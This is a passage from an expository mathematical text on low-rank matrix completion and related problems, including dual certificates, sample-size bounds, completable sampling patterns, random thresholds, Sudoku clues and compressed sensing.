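Suppose M is the true matrix and M + H is any other matrix that fits the known entries, so H is zero at those entries. We need to show that M + H has a larger nuclear norm than M.

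The proof splits any matrix into two parts. One part, which we can call the tangent part, consists of changes that we can make to M by adjusting its row patterns or its column patterns. The other part is the remainder. A *dual certificate* is a matrix Y that meets three conditions:

- Y is zero at every unknown entry.
- Its tangent part equals E = u₁v₁ᵀ + … + uᵣvᵣᵀ, which is M with every singular value replaced by 1.
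- The largest singular value of its remainder, which we can call s, is less than 1.

Y and H are never nonzero in the same place, so multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. A standard inequality for the nuclear norm then implies that

norm(M + H) ≥ norm(M) + (1 − s) × norm(remainder of H).

So the norm increases unless H has no remainder. To cover that case, the proof must also show that any change within the tangent part alters at least one known entry.

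For table A, the matrix with rows (3/4, 1/2) and (1/2, 0) is a dual certificate with s = 1/4. For table B, the only matrix that meets the first two conditions has s = 4, so there is no certificate.

For large matrices whose known entries are chosen at random, David Gross's *golfing scheme* constructs Y in stages. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) describe it in *Mathematics of Data Science*. We divide the known entries at random into batches and take E as the first target. We copy the target's values at the entries in the first batch, put zeros everywhere else, and scale up the resulting matrix to compensate for the batch's small share of the entries. This matrix equals the target on average, but any one batch leaves a random error. The tangent part of that error becomes the target for the second batch, and so on. Y is the sum of the scaled matrices from all the batches.

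With high probability, each batch of randomly chosen entries at least halves the certificate's error. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 5, the error starts at √5 and falls below one millionth after 22 halvings. The error doesn't have to reach zero, because an almost exact certificate is enough for the proof. Incoherence matters because a batch would probably miss a target concentrated in a few entries. Each batch needs roughly μ₀nr log n entries, and the number of batches grows in proportion to log n, so this argument requires a total proportional to μ₀nr log² n.

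### How many random entries are enough

The theorems below show that, for a fixed n by n matrix with randomly chosen known entries, minimising the nuclear norm recovers every entry exactly with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. Each theorem includes an unspecified constant C, and all logarithms are natural.

Candès and Recht proved that Cn^1.2 r log n entries are enough to recover an incoherent matrix if its rank is at most about n^0.2, which is only about 4 when n is 1,000. For higher ranks, the exponent rises from 1.2 to 1.25. They also needed a condition on *joint* coherence, which limits the largest entry of E to √(μ₁r)/n for some small number μ₁.

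Candès and Tao reduced the power of n to 1, which is the best possible. Their bound is Cμ²nr log⁶ n, where μ measures a stricter form of incoherence that also limits how similar the patterns in any two rows can be. For ranks below a fixed limit, they proved a smaller bound, Cμ⁴n log² n. The improvement in the general bound is mainly theoretical because log⁶ n is so large. With μ and every constant set to 1, their formula gives a smaller number than n^1.2 r log n only when the matrix has more than about 10⁵² rows.

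They also proved a lower bound on the number of entries that any method needs. Suppose 1,000 viewers and 1,000 films each divide into five groups of 200, and each viewer has an opinion, for or against, only on the films in her own group. The resulting matrix of 1s, −1s and zeros can have rank 5 and coherence μ₀ = 1. If a random sample contains none of a viewer's opinions on her own group's films, reversing all those opinions would not change the rank, the coherence or any known entry. By the theorem, a sample of fewer than about 37,300 entries, nearly four times the number of degrees of freedom, leaves the matrix undetermined with a probability of at least one quarter. In general, the lower bound is about μ₀nr log n, where the logarithm comes from the extra sampling needed to reach every row.

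Chen (2013) reports in *Incoherence-Optimal Matrix Completion* that Gross and Recht separately simplified the proof and reduced the sufficient number of entries to C max(μ₀, μ₁) nr log² n. Chen then showed that the condition on joint coherence is unnecessary, so Cμ₀nr log² n entries are enough. In the example with five groups, μ₀ is 1 but μ₁ is 5, so Chen's formula gives one fifth as many entries as the earlier one. For such matrices, the earlier bounds grew with the square of the rank. In Chen's tests on 900 by 900 matrices made of groups like these, the share of entries needed grew in proportion to the rank. The method also recovered matrices with ranks well above √900 = 30, which the earlier theorems did not cover.

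The best current bound, from *Near-Optimal Nonconvex Matrix Completion* (Cai, Lu and You, 2026), is smaller still, at Cμ₀nr log(2μ₀r) log n. For a fixed rank and coherence, this differs from the lower bound only by a constant factor.

| Result for the nuclear norm | Number of random entries that is enough | Value at n = 1,000 and r = 5 if C and all coherences are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Candès and Recht | Cn^1.25 r log n | 194,000 |
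| Candès and Tao | Cμ²nr log⁶ n | 543 million |
| Gross and Recht | C max(μ₀, μ₁) nr log² n | 239,000 |
| Chen | Cμ₀nr log² n | 239,000 |
| Best bound in Cai and colleagues | Cμ₀nr log(2μ₀r) log n | 80,000 |

The last column compares the formulas, but it can't be used to decide how many entries to collect, because the true constants may be far from 1. In the 2012 version of their paper, Candès and Recht report 50 trials for each of many combinations of size, rank and number of entries. They found much the same results for different values of n and suspected that their theoretical bounds were too cautious. Panish and Villani (2025), in *Matrix Completion*, found that recovery became almost exact once the sample exceeded a modest multiple of nr log² n. For a 300 by 300 matrix of rank 10, nr log² n is about 97,600, which is more than the matrix's 90,000 entries. Yet one of their methods recovered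 the overall structure of such a matrix from 30% of its entries.

### Faster methods

Minimising the nuclear norm is slow. Panish and Villani report that the direct approach takes minutes even for a 100 by 100 matrix. Faster programs store a matrix of rank r as the product of an n by r matrix and an r by n matrix, so the running example needs 10,000 numbers instead of a million. *Alternating minimisation*, for instance, holds one factor fixed, solves an ordinary least-squares problem for the other, and swaps their roles.

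These methods are *nonconvex*, so they can get stuck at a false minimum if they start in the wrong place. They also need the rank, or an estimate of it, in advance. Until recently, mathematicians could guarantee success only with far more known entries, typically a number that grew with r² or r³ instead of r.

In a September 2026 preprint, Cai and colleagues prove that the number of entries two nonconvex methods need grows only linearly with the rank r, apart from logarithmic factors. The number also depends on κ, the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one.

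| Method | Number of random entries that is enough |
|---|---|
| Riemannian gradient descent | Cμ₀nr log n log(nκ) |
| Riemannian Gauss–Newton | Cμ₀nr log n log(2μ₀rκ) |

Much of the improvement comes from a better starting estimate. The usual method fills the gaps with zeros, scales up the matrix to compensate, and keeps its r strongest layers. With few entries, random errors in the strongest layer can hide the weakest one. Cai and colleagues prove that for some matrices this method needs a number of entries proportional to κ². Their procedure estimates the strong layers first, subtracts them from the known entries, and then estimates the weaker layers from what is left. Each round reduces the error bound by a factor of four.

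Both methods then improve the fit step by step, keeping the matrix at rank r. Each gradient descent step reduces the error to at most three eighths of its previous value. Gauss–Newton steps require more computation, but the error eventually shrinks much faster, with each new error proportional to the square of the previous one.

With the new bounds, a fast method no longer needs many more known entries than a slow one, although the bounds are no lower than the best one for the nuclear norm. The guarantee assumes that the known entries are randomly chosen and exact, and that the rank is known. The proof also uses separate random subsets of these entries for different stages, while the program that the authors run uses all of them throughout.

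### Noise and approximate rank

Real ratings contain errors, and their matrix is at best close to low rank. The true matrix then doesn't fit the known entries exactly, so we can't expect to recover it exactly. We can instead look for the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that come close enough to the known entries, and ask how far it can be from the true matrix.

Panish and Villani give a standard bound. Let p be the share of entries that are known, and let δ be the square root of the sum of the squared errors in them. If the sum of squares of those errors is the only thing we know about them, then the square root of the sum of squared errors over the whole recovered matrix is, with high probability, at most

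4δ√(Cn/p) + 2δ.

This bound goes to zero as δ does, so tiny errors in the anchors cannot cause large errors elsewhere, but it is very weak as a practical guarantee. If the known entries have a typical error of ε, the bound allows a typical error of about 4√(Cn) × ε per entry in the recovered matrix. With n = 1,000 and C = 1, that is 126 times ε, so ratings accurate to 0.1 could lead to errors of more than 12 on a five-star scale.

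The bound is so large because it must cover the worst possible combination of errors. Independent random errors largely average out. In an ordinary linear fit with 9,975 free numbers and 100,000 measurements, the fitted values are typically off by about a third of the measurement error. This suggests what accuracy is possible for the running example with a tenth of its entries known, though completing a matrix is not a linear problem.

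Some error bounds do not require incoherence. *Infinite families of graphs and stable completion of arbitrary matrices, Part I* (2025) observes that one such bound depends instead on the size of the matrix's entries, and that it can guarantee exact recovery only in a limiting case.

If a few entries are grossly wrong, the solver must also work out which ones. Chen studies how to separate a low-rank matrix from a matrix that is mostly zeros when we see every entry of their sum. Here the condition on joint coherence is necessary for any fast algorithm, provided that finding hidden groups in random networks is as hard as computer scientists believe.

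When a matrix only approximately has rank r, we can treat the part the r strongest layers leave out as further noise. A higher rank leaves out less but has more degrees of freedom. MovieLens 100K, a public data set, contains 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 viewers, about 6% of the possible ratings. A matrix of this size has 26,150 degrees of freedom at rank 10, and at rank 39 its degrees of freedom outnumber the ratings. Panish and Villani chose the rank by testing predictions on ratings they had held back, and a fairly small rank gave the best results. They note that earlier work on Netflix ratings typically needed only 5 to 20 layers.

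Knowledge about the rows and columns can reduce the number of anchors needed. *Sample-efficient inductive matrix completion with noise and inexact side-information* (2026) considers the case where every column pattern is a combination of a₁ known features of the rows, and every row pattern is a combination of a₂ known features of the columns. For viewers and films, these might be ages and genres. The unknown part is an a₁ by a₂ matrix of rank r. With 50 features of each kind, a matrix of rank 5 has 5 × (50 + 50 − 5) = 475 degrees of freedom instead of 9,975. If the features leave out something that affects the ratings, no combination of them can reproduce its effect, however many ratings are known.

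## Which patterns of entries determine a low-rank matrix

In the film table at the start of the last section, fourteen known ratings determined all twenty because of their positions in the table. If the fourteen had included no ratings for one film, none of that film's ratings could have been determined. Theorems about random samples give the probability that a sample determines the whole table, but an analyst often has one table with specific gaps and wants to know whether its known entries determine the rest.

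### Rank one: multiplying along a path

The known entries of a table form a graph with a point for each row and each column, and a line between a row and a column if the entry where they meet is known. The known entries determine a rank-1 table with no zeros if and only if this graph is connected. In the table below, the five bold entries are known.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
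| Row 1 | **2** | **3** | 5 |
| Row 2 | 4 | **6** | **10** |
| Row 3 | 6 | 9 | **15** |

The lines form a chain: row 3, column 3, row 2, column 2, row 1, column 1. To find the entry in row 3 and column 1, we follow the chain between them, dividing and multiplying in turn:

15 ÷ 10 × 6 ÷ 3 × 2 = 6.

This works because each entry is a row factor uᵢ times a column factor vⱼ. The factors of the rows and columns in the middle of the path cancel, leaving u₃v₁. A connected graph has a path from every row to every column, so we can compute every missing entry this way.

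If the graph is not connected, we can double one component's row factors and halve its column factors. This leaves every known entry unchanged, because its row and column are in the same component, but it changes entries whose row and column are in different components, so the table has a second completion.

If each known entry is drawn as a line joining its row to its column, connecting all n₁ rows and n₂ columns takes at least n₁ + n₂ − 1 lines, which is also the number of degrees of freedom at rank 1. That many entries determine the matrix if they form a tree, a connected graph without loops. In a 3 by 3 table, 81 of the 126 ways to choose five entries form a tree. The four entries in the top-left corner and the 15 in the bottom-right corner do not. The four form a loop, so any three of them already give the fourth, and no line connects them to the 15.

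When the known entries contain errors, different paths give different estimates of the same missing entry. *The Algebraic Combinatorial Approach for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Király, Theran and Tomioka, 2012) describes how to weight these estimates. At rank 1, the pattern of known entries and their typical measurement errors are enough to predict the relative error of each missing entry without computing its value.

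### One gap in a block

At higher ranks, small blocks take the place of paths. In a matrix of rank r, every block of r + 1 rows and r + 1 columns has determinant zero. If we know all but one entry of such a block, this usually gives the last one. Here are three viewers' ratings of films 1, 2 and 4 from the earlier table, which has rank 2:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 6 | 4 |
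| Ben | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Cara | 9 | 0 | x |

The determinant is 162 − 27x, so x = 6. The number multiplying x is the determinant of the 2 by 2 block that remains when we delete Cara's row and the column for film 4. As long as that number is not zero, x has exactly one possible value.

Each new entry may leave another block with a single gap, so we can sometimes fill a whole table by repeating this step. For example, r complete rows and r complete columns determine all the other entries if the block where they cross has a nonzero determinant. But some tables have no block with a single gap, even though their known entries allow only a few completions.

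### The completion matrix

Singer and Cucuringu test a pattern without trying to fill in the table. They adapt the rank test for rigid sensor networks. Any matrix of rank r has entries of the form uᵢ · vⱼ, where uᵢ and vⱼ are lists of r numbers for row i and column j. Suppose these numbers start to change, with velocities u̇ᵢ and v̇ⱼ. A known entry stays constant only if

uᵢ · v̇ⱼ + vⱼ · u̇ᵢ = 0.

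Each known entry gives one such equation, and the coefficients form the *completion matrix*. This matrix has one row for each known entry, r columns for each row of the table, and another r columns for each column of the table.

Some changes to the lists have no effect on the table. At rank 1, for example, we can double all the row factors and halve all the column factors. There are r² independent changes of this kind, so the rank of the completion matrix is at most

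r(n₁ + n₂) − r² = r(n₁ + n₂ − r),

the number of degrees of freedom. When the rank reaches this maximum, the pattern is *locally completable*: no continuous change to the table preserves both its rank and its known entries. In the 3 by 3 example, the chain gives a completion matrix of rank 5, the maximum, while the loop and the separate entry give rank 4.

As with sensor positions, random values of uᵢ and vⱼ almost certainly give the same rank as the true values, so an analyst can run the test without knowing the true values. Singer and Cucuringu ran the test at rank 2 on tables with about 10,000 rows and columns, and it took less than half a minute on a desktop computer.

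Király and colleagues extend the test to a single missing entry by adding the row it would contribute to the completion matrix. If the rank does not rise, the missing entry can take only finitely many values, even if other entries could still take infinitely many. The exchange property holds here too, so removing redundant entries from a locally completable pattern until none is redundant always leaves r(n₁ + n₂ − r) entries.

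### Finitely many completions or exactly one

A pattern is *finitely completable* if a generic matrix of the given rank has only finitely many completions, and *uniquely completable* if it has exactly one. Local completability is equivalent to finite completability. Finite and unique completability are equivalent at rank 1 but not at rank 2. The following table has rank 2 and four unknown entries.

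| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | a | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | b | −1 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 8 | 12 | c | 2 |
| Row 4 | 9 | 19 | −1 | d |

Every 3 by 3 block has at least two gaps. Two of the blocks contain only a and b as unknowns, and setting their determinants to zero gives

- ab − 6a − 4b + 21 = 0, from rows 1, 2 and 3 and columns 1, 2 and 4;
- ab − 19a + 9b + 21 = 0, from rows 1, 2 and 4 and columns 1, 2 and 3.

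Subtracting one equation from the other gives a = b. Then a² − 10a + 21 = 0, so a is 3 or 7, and each value fixes c and d. The diagonal is either 7, 7, 0, 3 or 3, 3, 4, 5, and its four cells form an unavoidable set. The completion matrix has full rank because neither solution can change gradually while the known entries stay fixed, but the rank test cannot detect a second solution that is not close to the first.

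The table has twelve known entries, which equals its number of degrees of freedom. Other patterns with twelve entries behave differently.

| Twelve known entries in a 4 by 4 matrix of rank 2 | Completions of a generic matrix |
|---|---|
| all entries in the first two rows and first two columns | one |
| all entries off the diagonal | two |
| all entries in the first three rows | infinitely many |

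More known entries can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the table has a fifth column with known entries 1, 2 and 3 in its first three rows. In the solution with a = 7, row 3 is the sum of rows 1 and 2, which fits the new column. In the solution with a = 3, row 3 is three times row 1 minus row 2, which would make the new column's third entry 1 instead of 3.

Király and colleagues prove that the number of completions of a generic matrix depends only on its rank and the pattern of known entries, if completions may contain complex numbers. If completions must be real, the number can vary between generic matrices with the same rank and pattern. Garamvölgyi and colleagues cite a pattern for symmetric matrices that determines some generic real matrices but not others.

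Király and colleagues test for uniqueness by looking for a matrix S that is zero at every unknown entry. The lists vⱼ, weighted by the entries in any row of S, must sum to zero, and so must the lists uᵢ, weighted by the entries in any column. If a finitely completable pattern allows such an S with rank min(n₁, n₂) − r, the pattern is uniquely completable. The 4 by 4 pattern with an unknown diagonal allows only S = 0. Adding one diagonal entry allows an S of rank 2, which is the required 4 − 2.

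Passing the test is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. A tree at rank 1 fails because it allows only S = 0, yet it determines every entry. Singer and Cucuringu earlier proposed a similar test, by analogy with the stress matrix for sensor networks, but incorrectly treated failure as proof that a pattern is not uniquely completable.

### Conditions on the pattern

Some patterns are easy to rule out. Király and colleagues show that a finitely completable pattern has at least r known entries in every row and column, and that its graph stays connected after the removal of any r − 1 edges. The pattern must also contain a set of r(n₁ + n₂ − r) known entries with at most r(p + q − r) of them in any block of p rows and q columns, where p and q are at least r.

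These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Király and colleagues give a 5 by 5 pattern for rank 2 that meets all of them, with 16 known entries for 16 degrees of freedom:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | known | known | known | | |
| Row 2 | known | known | known | | |
| Row 3 | known | known | | known | known |
| Row 4 | | | known | known | known |
| Row 5 | | | known | known | known |

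The centre is the only missing entry in both the top-left and bottom-right 3 by 3 blocks, so each block determines it. Calculating it twice can expose an error in the data, but it leaves too few conditions to determine the rest of the table. The other eight missing entries still have infinitely many possible values.

*A Characterization of Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Pimentel-Alarcón, Boston and Nowak, 2015) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for finite completability, but only for matrices with exactly r + 1 known entries in each column. All the columns of a rank-r matrix lie in one r-dimensional space, which has r(n₁ − r) degrees of freedom. A column with only r known entries fits almost any such space. A column with one more known entry imposes a constraint that can remove one degree of freedom.

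Finitely many spaces remain exactly when the table contains r(n₁ − r) columns such that any n of them together have known entries in at least n/r + r different rows. In the 4 by 4 example with the unknown diagonal, the condition requires four columns.

| Columns chosen | Rows required | Rows with a known entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

Three columns with their known entries in the same three rows would fail, because three is less than the required 3.5. Two such columns already determine how those rows are related, so the third adds no new information about them.

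Another n₁ − r columns are enough to make the solution unique if any n of them together have known entries in at least n + r rows. For a table with 1,000 rows and rank 5, the two conditions together require 5,970 columns with six known entries each, or 35,820 entries in total. This is only 995 more than the number of degrees of freedom. The extra columns are not always necessary. In the 4 by 4 example, one was enough, although the condition specifies two.

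If a pattern meets these conditions and the true matrix is generic and has rank r, any rank-r matrix that fits the known entries must be the true one, whatever method produced it. This guarantee does not depend on incoherence or random sampling, but it does not ensure that an algorithm will find the matrix. Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues ran a standard completion program on patterns that met the conditions with r + 1 entries per column, and it gave the wrong matrix in every trial. *Matrix Completion from General Deterministic Sampling Patterns* (2023) also notes that their criteria came without a practical algorithm.

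Garamvölgyi and colleagues study symmetric matrices whose entries are the dot products pᵢ · pⱼ for n lists of r numbers, as in a table of covariances. They prove that if n is large enough, any pattern with at least (n + r + 1)/2 known entries in every row, a little more than half, determines a generic matrix of this kind.

Knowing exactly half of the entries may not determine the matrix. Suppose the items form two equal groups and we know only the products between items in different groups. Doubling every list in one group and halving every list in the other changes the unknown entries but none of the known ones. The published proof requires more than 100,000r² rows, though its authors believe that far fewer would be enough.

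No such rule works for rectangular tables unless it also requires the known entries to connect the rows and columns well. Garamvölgyi and colleagues prove that a pattern is uniquely completable at rank r if its graph stays connected after the removal of any set of rows and columns up to a size proportional to r³. At rank 2, that size is above a million. They conjecture that staying connected after any seven removals is enough for finite completability at rank 2, and they construct patterns that stay connected after any six removals but are not finitely completable.

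They also prove a condition that is easier to use. For ranks of 2 or more, a pattern is uniquely completable if it stays finitely completable after any one row or column is removed. Checking this takes n₁ + n₂ runs of the rank test. This condition is not necessary either. Two complete rows and two complete columns determine a 4 by 4 matrix of rank 2, but removing one of those rows leaves some columns with only one known entry.

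One can build patterns that are easy to fill instead of testing given ones. *Infinite families of graphs and stable completion of arbitrary matrices, Part I* describes patterns in which the known entries trace paths through the matrix. At rank 2, a suitable closed path encloses rectangles that we can fill in order, because each missing entry belongs to a 3 by 3 block whose other eight entries are on the path or already found. For higher ranks, the patterns use several nested staircases. The preprint also gives a convex method that recovers the matrix and tolerates small errors, but the computation grows quickly with the number of steps in the path. These families give only sufficient conditions, since many other patterns also determine a matrix.

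Nobody has characterized all uniquely completable patterns for any rank above 1. Any given pattern can be tested for finite completability with the completion matrix, but the calculation uses random numbers. According to Garamvölgyi and colleagues, no efficient algorithm that avoids random choices is known for ranks of 2 or more.

### When a good pattern fails

All of these results for ranks above 1 assume a generic matrix. A 3 by 3 block with one gap is a uniquely completable pattern at rank 2, but it does not determine this matrix:

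| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 6 | x |

Column 2 is twice column 1, so the determinant is zero and the rank is 2 for every value of x. The same thing happens at rank 1 when the known entry we would divide by is zero.

Such coincidences have probability zero if the numbers come from a continuous distribution, but real tables often don't. Ratings are usually whole numbers from 1 to 5, so two films can easily have proportional ratings from the same two viewers. Structure in the data can also cause failures. In the earlier example of five groups of viewers who have opinions only on their own group's films, most entries are zero. Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues point out that matrices divided into blocks like this form a set of measure zero, so their theorem does not cover them, even though an analyst might have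 good reason to expect such blocks.

A matrix can also be generic but close to a special one. Suppose the true rows are (1, 2, 3), (2, 4.1, 5) and (3, 6.1, 8), and only the 8 is missing. Setting the determinant to zero recovers the 8. But if someone records the 6.1 as 6.2, the same calculation gives 7, an error ten times as large as the one in the data. The pattern guarantees a single answer in both cases, but the accuracy of that answer depends on the values.

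## Random anchors and sharp thresholds

The tests in the last section apply to an existing pattern of known values. Someone who plans to verify facts at random has no pattern yet and wants to know how many to verify. On the 4 by 4 Sudoku board, the chance that random clues fix the grid rises gradually as clues are added. In many larger problems the chance rises much more steeply, and theory can predict where the rise occurs.

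Adding a correct anchor to a defining set always gives another defining set, because an extra true value cannot admit new solutions. This makes being a defining set a *monotone* property. Suppose we verify each unknown independently with probability p. As p rises from 0 to 1, so does the chance that the verified values fix the solution, and at some value p\* that chance equals one half.

Bollobás and Thomason proved that every monotone property has a *threshold*. As the problems grow, the chance of success goes to 0 if p/p\* goes to 0, and to 1 if p/p\* grows without bound. They were studying networks, but *Discrete mathematics* notes that their proof covers any monotone family of subsets of a finite set, so it also applies to defining sets.

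*Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (Perkins, 2024) gives a short proof. If ten independent samples at p\* are pooled, the pool contains each unknown with probability at most 10p\*. The pool can fail only if all ten samples fail, which has probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Conversely, ten pooled samples at p\*/10 have at most an even chance of success, so each of them alone has at most a 6.7% chance. The theorem is useful only when p\* is small. For the example grid, p\* is above 0.4, so 10p\* is more than the whole board.

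A threshold p\* is *sharp* if a small relative change in p turns almost certain failure into almost certain success. Formally, for every ε > 0, the chance of success goes to 0 at (1 − ε)p\* and to 1 at (1 + ε)p\* as n grows. Otherwise the threshold is *coarse*. A single component of n claims, linked by "same" and "opposite", has a coarse threshold. One anchor fixes the whole component, so if we verify c claims on average, the chance of success is about 1 − e^(−c). This chance is 10% at c ≈ 0.105 and 90% at c ≈ 2.3, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many verified claims, however large n is.

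*Combinatorial theorems relative to a random set* (2014) summarises a criterion due to Friedgut: roughly, a property has a sharp threshold if and only if it depends on the whole structure rather than a small part of it. If a problem has a single component, one verified claim anywhere settles it, but with many components, success depends on anchors throughout the problem.

### The coupon-collector cost

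Suppose a problem has m unavoidable sets of s unknowns each, and no two sets overlap. Random anchors miss a given set with probability (1 − p)^s, which is about e^(−ps) when p is small. The expected number of missed sets is therefore about m·e^(−ps), which falls to 1 when p = (ln m)/s. If the sets contain all the unknowns, this takes about m ln m anchors, whereas choosing one unknown from each set takes only m. Hitting every set by random selection is known as the coupon-collector problem, after a collector who buys coupons at random and keeps getting duplicates.

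For 1,000 components of 1,000 claims each, 1,000 chosen anchors are enough. Random anchors compare as follows.

| Chance of fixing all million claims | Random anchors needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 5,400 |
| 50% | about 7,200 |
| 99% | about 11,400 |

Candès and Tao's lower bound contains a logarithm because randomly chosen entries must include at least one from every row and column. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 1 with no zeros, 1,999 well-placed entries determine the rest. If the entries are chosen at random, it takes about 7,900 to have an even chance of covering every row and column.

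Small unavoidable sets are even harder to hit with random clues, because the estimate of m ln m holds only if s is well above ln m. The cyclic Latin square of order 100 divides into 2,500 disjoint rectangles of four cells, and 2,500 chosen clues fix it. Random clues must fill about 8,700 cells, or 87% of the board, to have an even chance of hitting every rectangle. For larger squares of even order n, the share of cells that can stay blank shrinks roughly as √(2/n), so random clues must eventually fill nearly the whole board.

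Park and Pham proved a conjecture of Kahn and Kalai that limits how far a threshold can lie above a simple lower bound. If the expected number of critical sets in a random sample is at most 1/2, the sample has at most an even chance of fixing the solution. The same argument works if we count smaller sets, as long as every critical set contains at least one of them. The lower bound, q, is the largest p for which some such collection of sets has an expected count of at most 1/2. According to Perkins, p\* is at most a constant times q times the logarithm of the size of the largest critical set.

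The thousand components have 1,000^1,000 critical sets, and a random sample contains (1,000p)^1,000 of them on average. This number is negligible until p is almost 1/1,000, or 1,000 anchors. The true threshold, 7,200, is higher by a factor of about ln 1,000, so random sampling here needs about as many extra anchors as the theorem allows.

### Random comparisons

Comparisons can also arrive at random. If someone chooses the pairs, it takes n − 1 exact comparisons to connect n unknowns so that one anchor fixes them all. For 1,000 unknowns, that is 999 comparisons. For random pairs, Erdős and Rényi found a sharp threshold at about (n ln n)/2 comparisons. The half appears because each comparison involves two unknowns. With (n/2)(ln n + c) comparisons, the chance that all the unknowns are connected approaches exp(−e^(−c)) as n grows. For 1,000 unknowns, about 3,600 random comparisons give an even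 chance of connecting them all.

Most unknowns join up long before that. Markbreit (2026), in *Percolation on Finite Graphs*, a set of lecture notes from a course by Michael Krivelevich, describes the stages. Let c now be the average number of comparisons per unknown. If c is below 1, even the largest component has a size that grows only as log n. If c is above 1, a single *giant component* contains a fixed share y of all the unknowns, and the others remain tiny. An unknown is outside the giant component only if none of its neighbours is inside, which has probability e^(−cy), so

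y = 1 − e^(−cy).

| Random comparisons among 1,000 unknowns | Share in the giant component |
|---|---|
| 550 | 18% |
| 750 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 80% |
| 1,500 | 94% |
| 2,000 | 98% |

These shares are limits for large n, so they are approximate for 1,000 unknowns. After about 2,500 comparisons, the only unknowns outside the largest connected group are typically isolated ones, about seven on average. In large problems, the comparison that involves the last isolated unknown almost always connects the whole graph.

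Random comparisons therefore become very inefficient near the end. After 1,500 of them, one anchor in the giant component fixes 94% of the unknowns. Markbreit gives a formula for the number of small components, which implies that the other 60 or so unknowns form about 54 components, most of them single unknowns. Choosing one anchor in each component, about 55 in all, would then fix everything, bringing the total to about 1,555 facts. Connecting the graph by random comparisons alone would typically take more than twice as many facts.

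### Random Sudoku clues

In ordinary Sudoku, 17 random cells miss a given four-cell unavoidable set with probability

(64 × 63 × 62 × 61)/(81 × 80 × 79 × 78) ≈ 0.38.

If a grid has ten such sets with no cells in common, the chance of meeting all ten is at most 0.62¹⁰, or about 0.8%.

| Random clues | Chance of missing one given set | Highest possible chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 38% | 0.8% |
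| 30 | 15% | 20% |
| 40 | 6% | 53% |
| 50 | 2% | 83% |
| 60 | 0.4% | 96% |

This grid needs at least 40 random clues for an even chance of a unique solution. The true number may be higher, because the clues must also include a cell from every other unavoidable set. At 17 clues, the upper limit of 0.8% is far above the actual chance. There are about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose 17 cells, and no grid has more than 29 known 17-clue puzzles. Even for a grid with 29, a random choice of 17 cells has about a 2 in 10¹⁶ chance of giving one of them.

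### Chosen clues on a random network

In a 2025 preprint, Dippel and colleagues study a problem in which the constraints are random but the clues are not. Each of n points is linked at random to three others, and the points are coloured with three colours so that linked points differ. Dippel and colleagues prove that for nearly all large networks of this kind, about n/3 clues are enough to fix at least one colouring.

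No colouring of such a network has a defining set with fewer than n/4 + 1/2 clues. By an earlier theorem, any defining set lets a solver fill in the blanks one at a time, because each blank in turn already has neighbours of two different colours. The blanks therefore cannot form a closed loop, since the first one to be filled would still have two blank neighbours. Without loops, n − s blanks have at most n − s − 1 links among themselves, where s is the number of clues. Each clue accounts for at most three other links, and there are 3n/2 links in total, so

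3s + (n − s − 1) ≥ 3n/2.

This gives s ≥ n/4 + 1/2. Dippel and colleagues conjecture that n/4 is close to the true number. In simulations with 60 points, they found a solution with the minimum of 16 clues for about half the networks, and 17 clues were almost always enough for the rest.

These numbers apply when a puzzle maker chooses the colouring and the clues together. The algorithm in the proof picks colours so that many points' colours follow from those of their neighbours. A given colouring can be much harder to fix with random clues. If a point's three neighbours all have the same colour, the point could take either of the other two colours, so it must be a clue. If a colouring has 100 such points, choosing a random 90% of the network as clues includes all 100 about three times in 100,000.

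### When the answer is unique but hard to find

Random measurements can avoid the coupon-collector problem if each one involves all the unknowns. *Compressed sensing* uses random weighted sums to recover a list of d numbers when only s of them are nonzero. Verifying individual numbers at random would be inefficient, because each nonzero number could change without increasing the count of nonzero numbers, so all of them must be anchors. But s + 1 random sums are enough, because with probability one no other list with at most s nonzero numbers fits them.

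Finding that list by trying every possible set of s positions is impractical unless the list is short. The usual method, *ℓ₁ minimisation*, picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that fit the measurements. It is analogous to minimising a matrix's nuclear norm, and it needs more measurements than are required to make the solution unique.

*Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) explains why this method has a sharp threshold. The changes to the true list that leave all m random sums the same form a random subspace of dimension d − m. The changes that would reduce the sum of absolute values form a cone. The method succeeds exactly when the subspace and the cone share no direction.

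The *statistical dimension* of a cone is the average squared length of a random vector after projection onto the cone. For an ordinary subspace this equals the usual dimension, so it acts as a count of effective degrees of freedom. The method usually succeeds when m exceeds the statistical dimension and usually fails when m is below it. The transition is at most about √d wide.

If 100,000 of a million unknowns are nonzero, 100,001 random sums are enough to make the solution unique, but ℓ₁ minimisation needs about 329,000 to find it. By the theorem, it succeeds less than 1% of the time with 7,000 fewer sums and more than 99% of the time with 7,000 more. Between 100,001 and about 329,000 sums, the method usually returns a wrong answer even though the data determine the right one.

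The proof assumes sums whose weights are drawn from a normal distribution. Donoho and Tanner had already run millions of computations with many kinds of random measurement in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (2009), and the thresholds appeared to be in the same places. Statistical tests found small differences, which shrank as the problems grew.

These thresholds apply to a typical sparse list. Guaranteeing that the same set of measurements will recover every list with s nonzero numbers requires more measurements. *Average Case Recovery Analysis of Tomographic Compressive Sensing* (2012) describes this as the difference between Donoho and Tanner's weak and strong thresholds.

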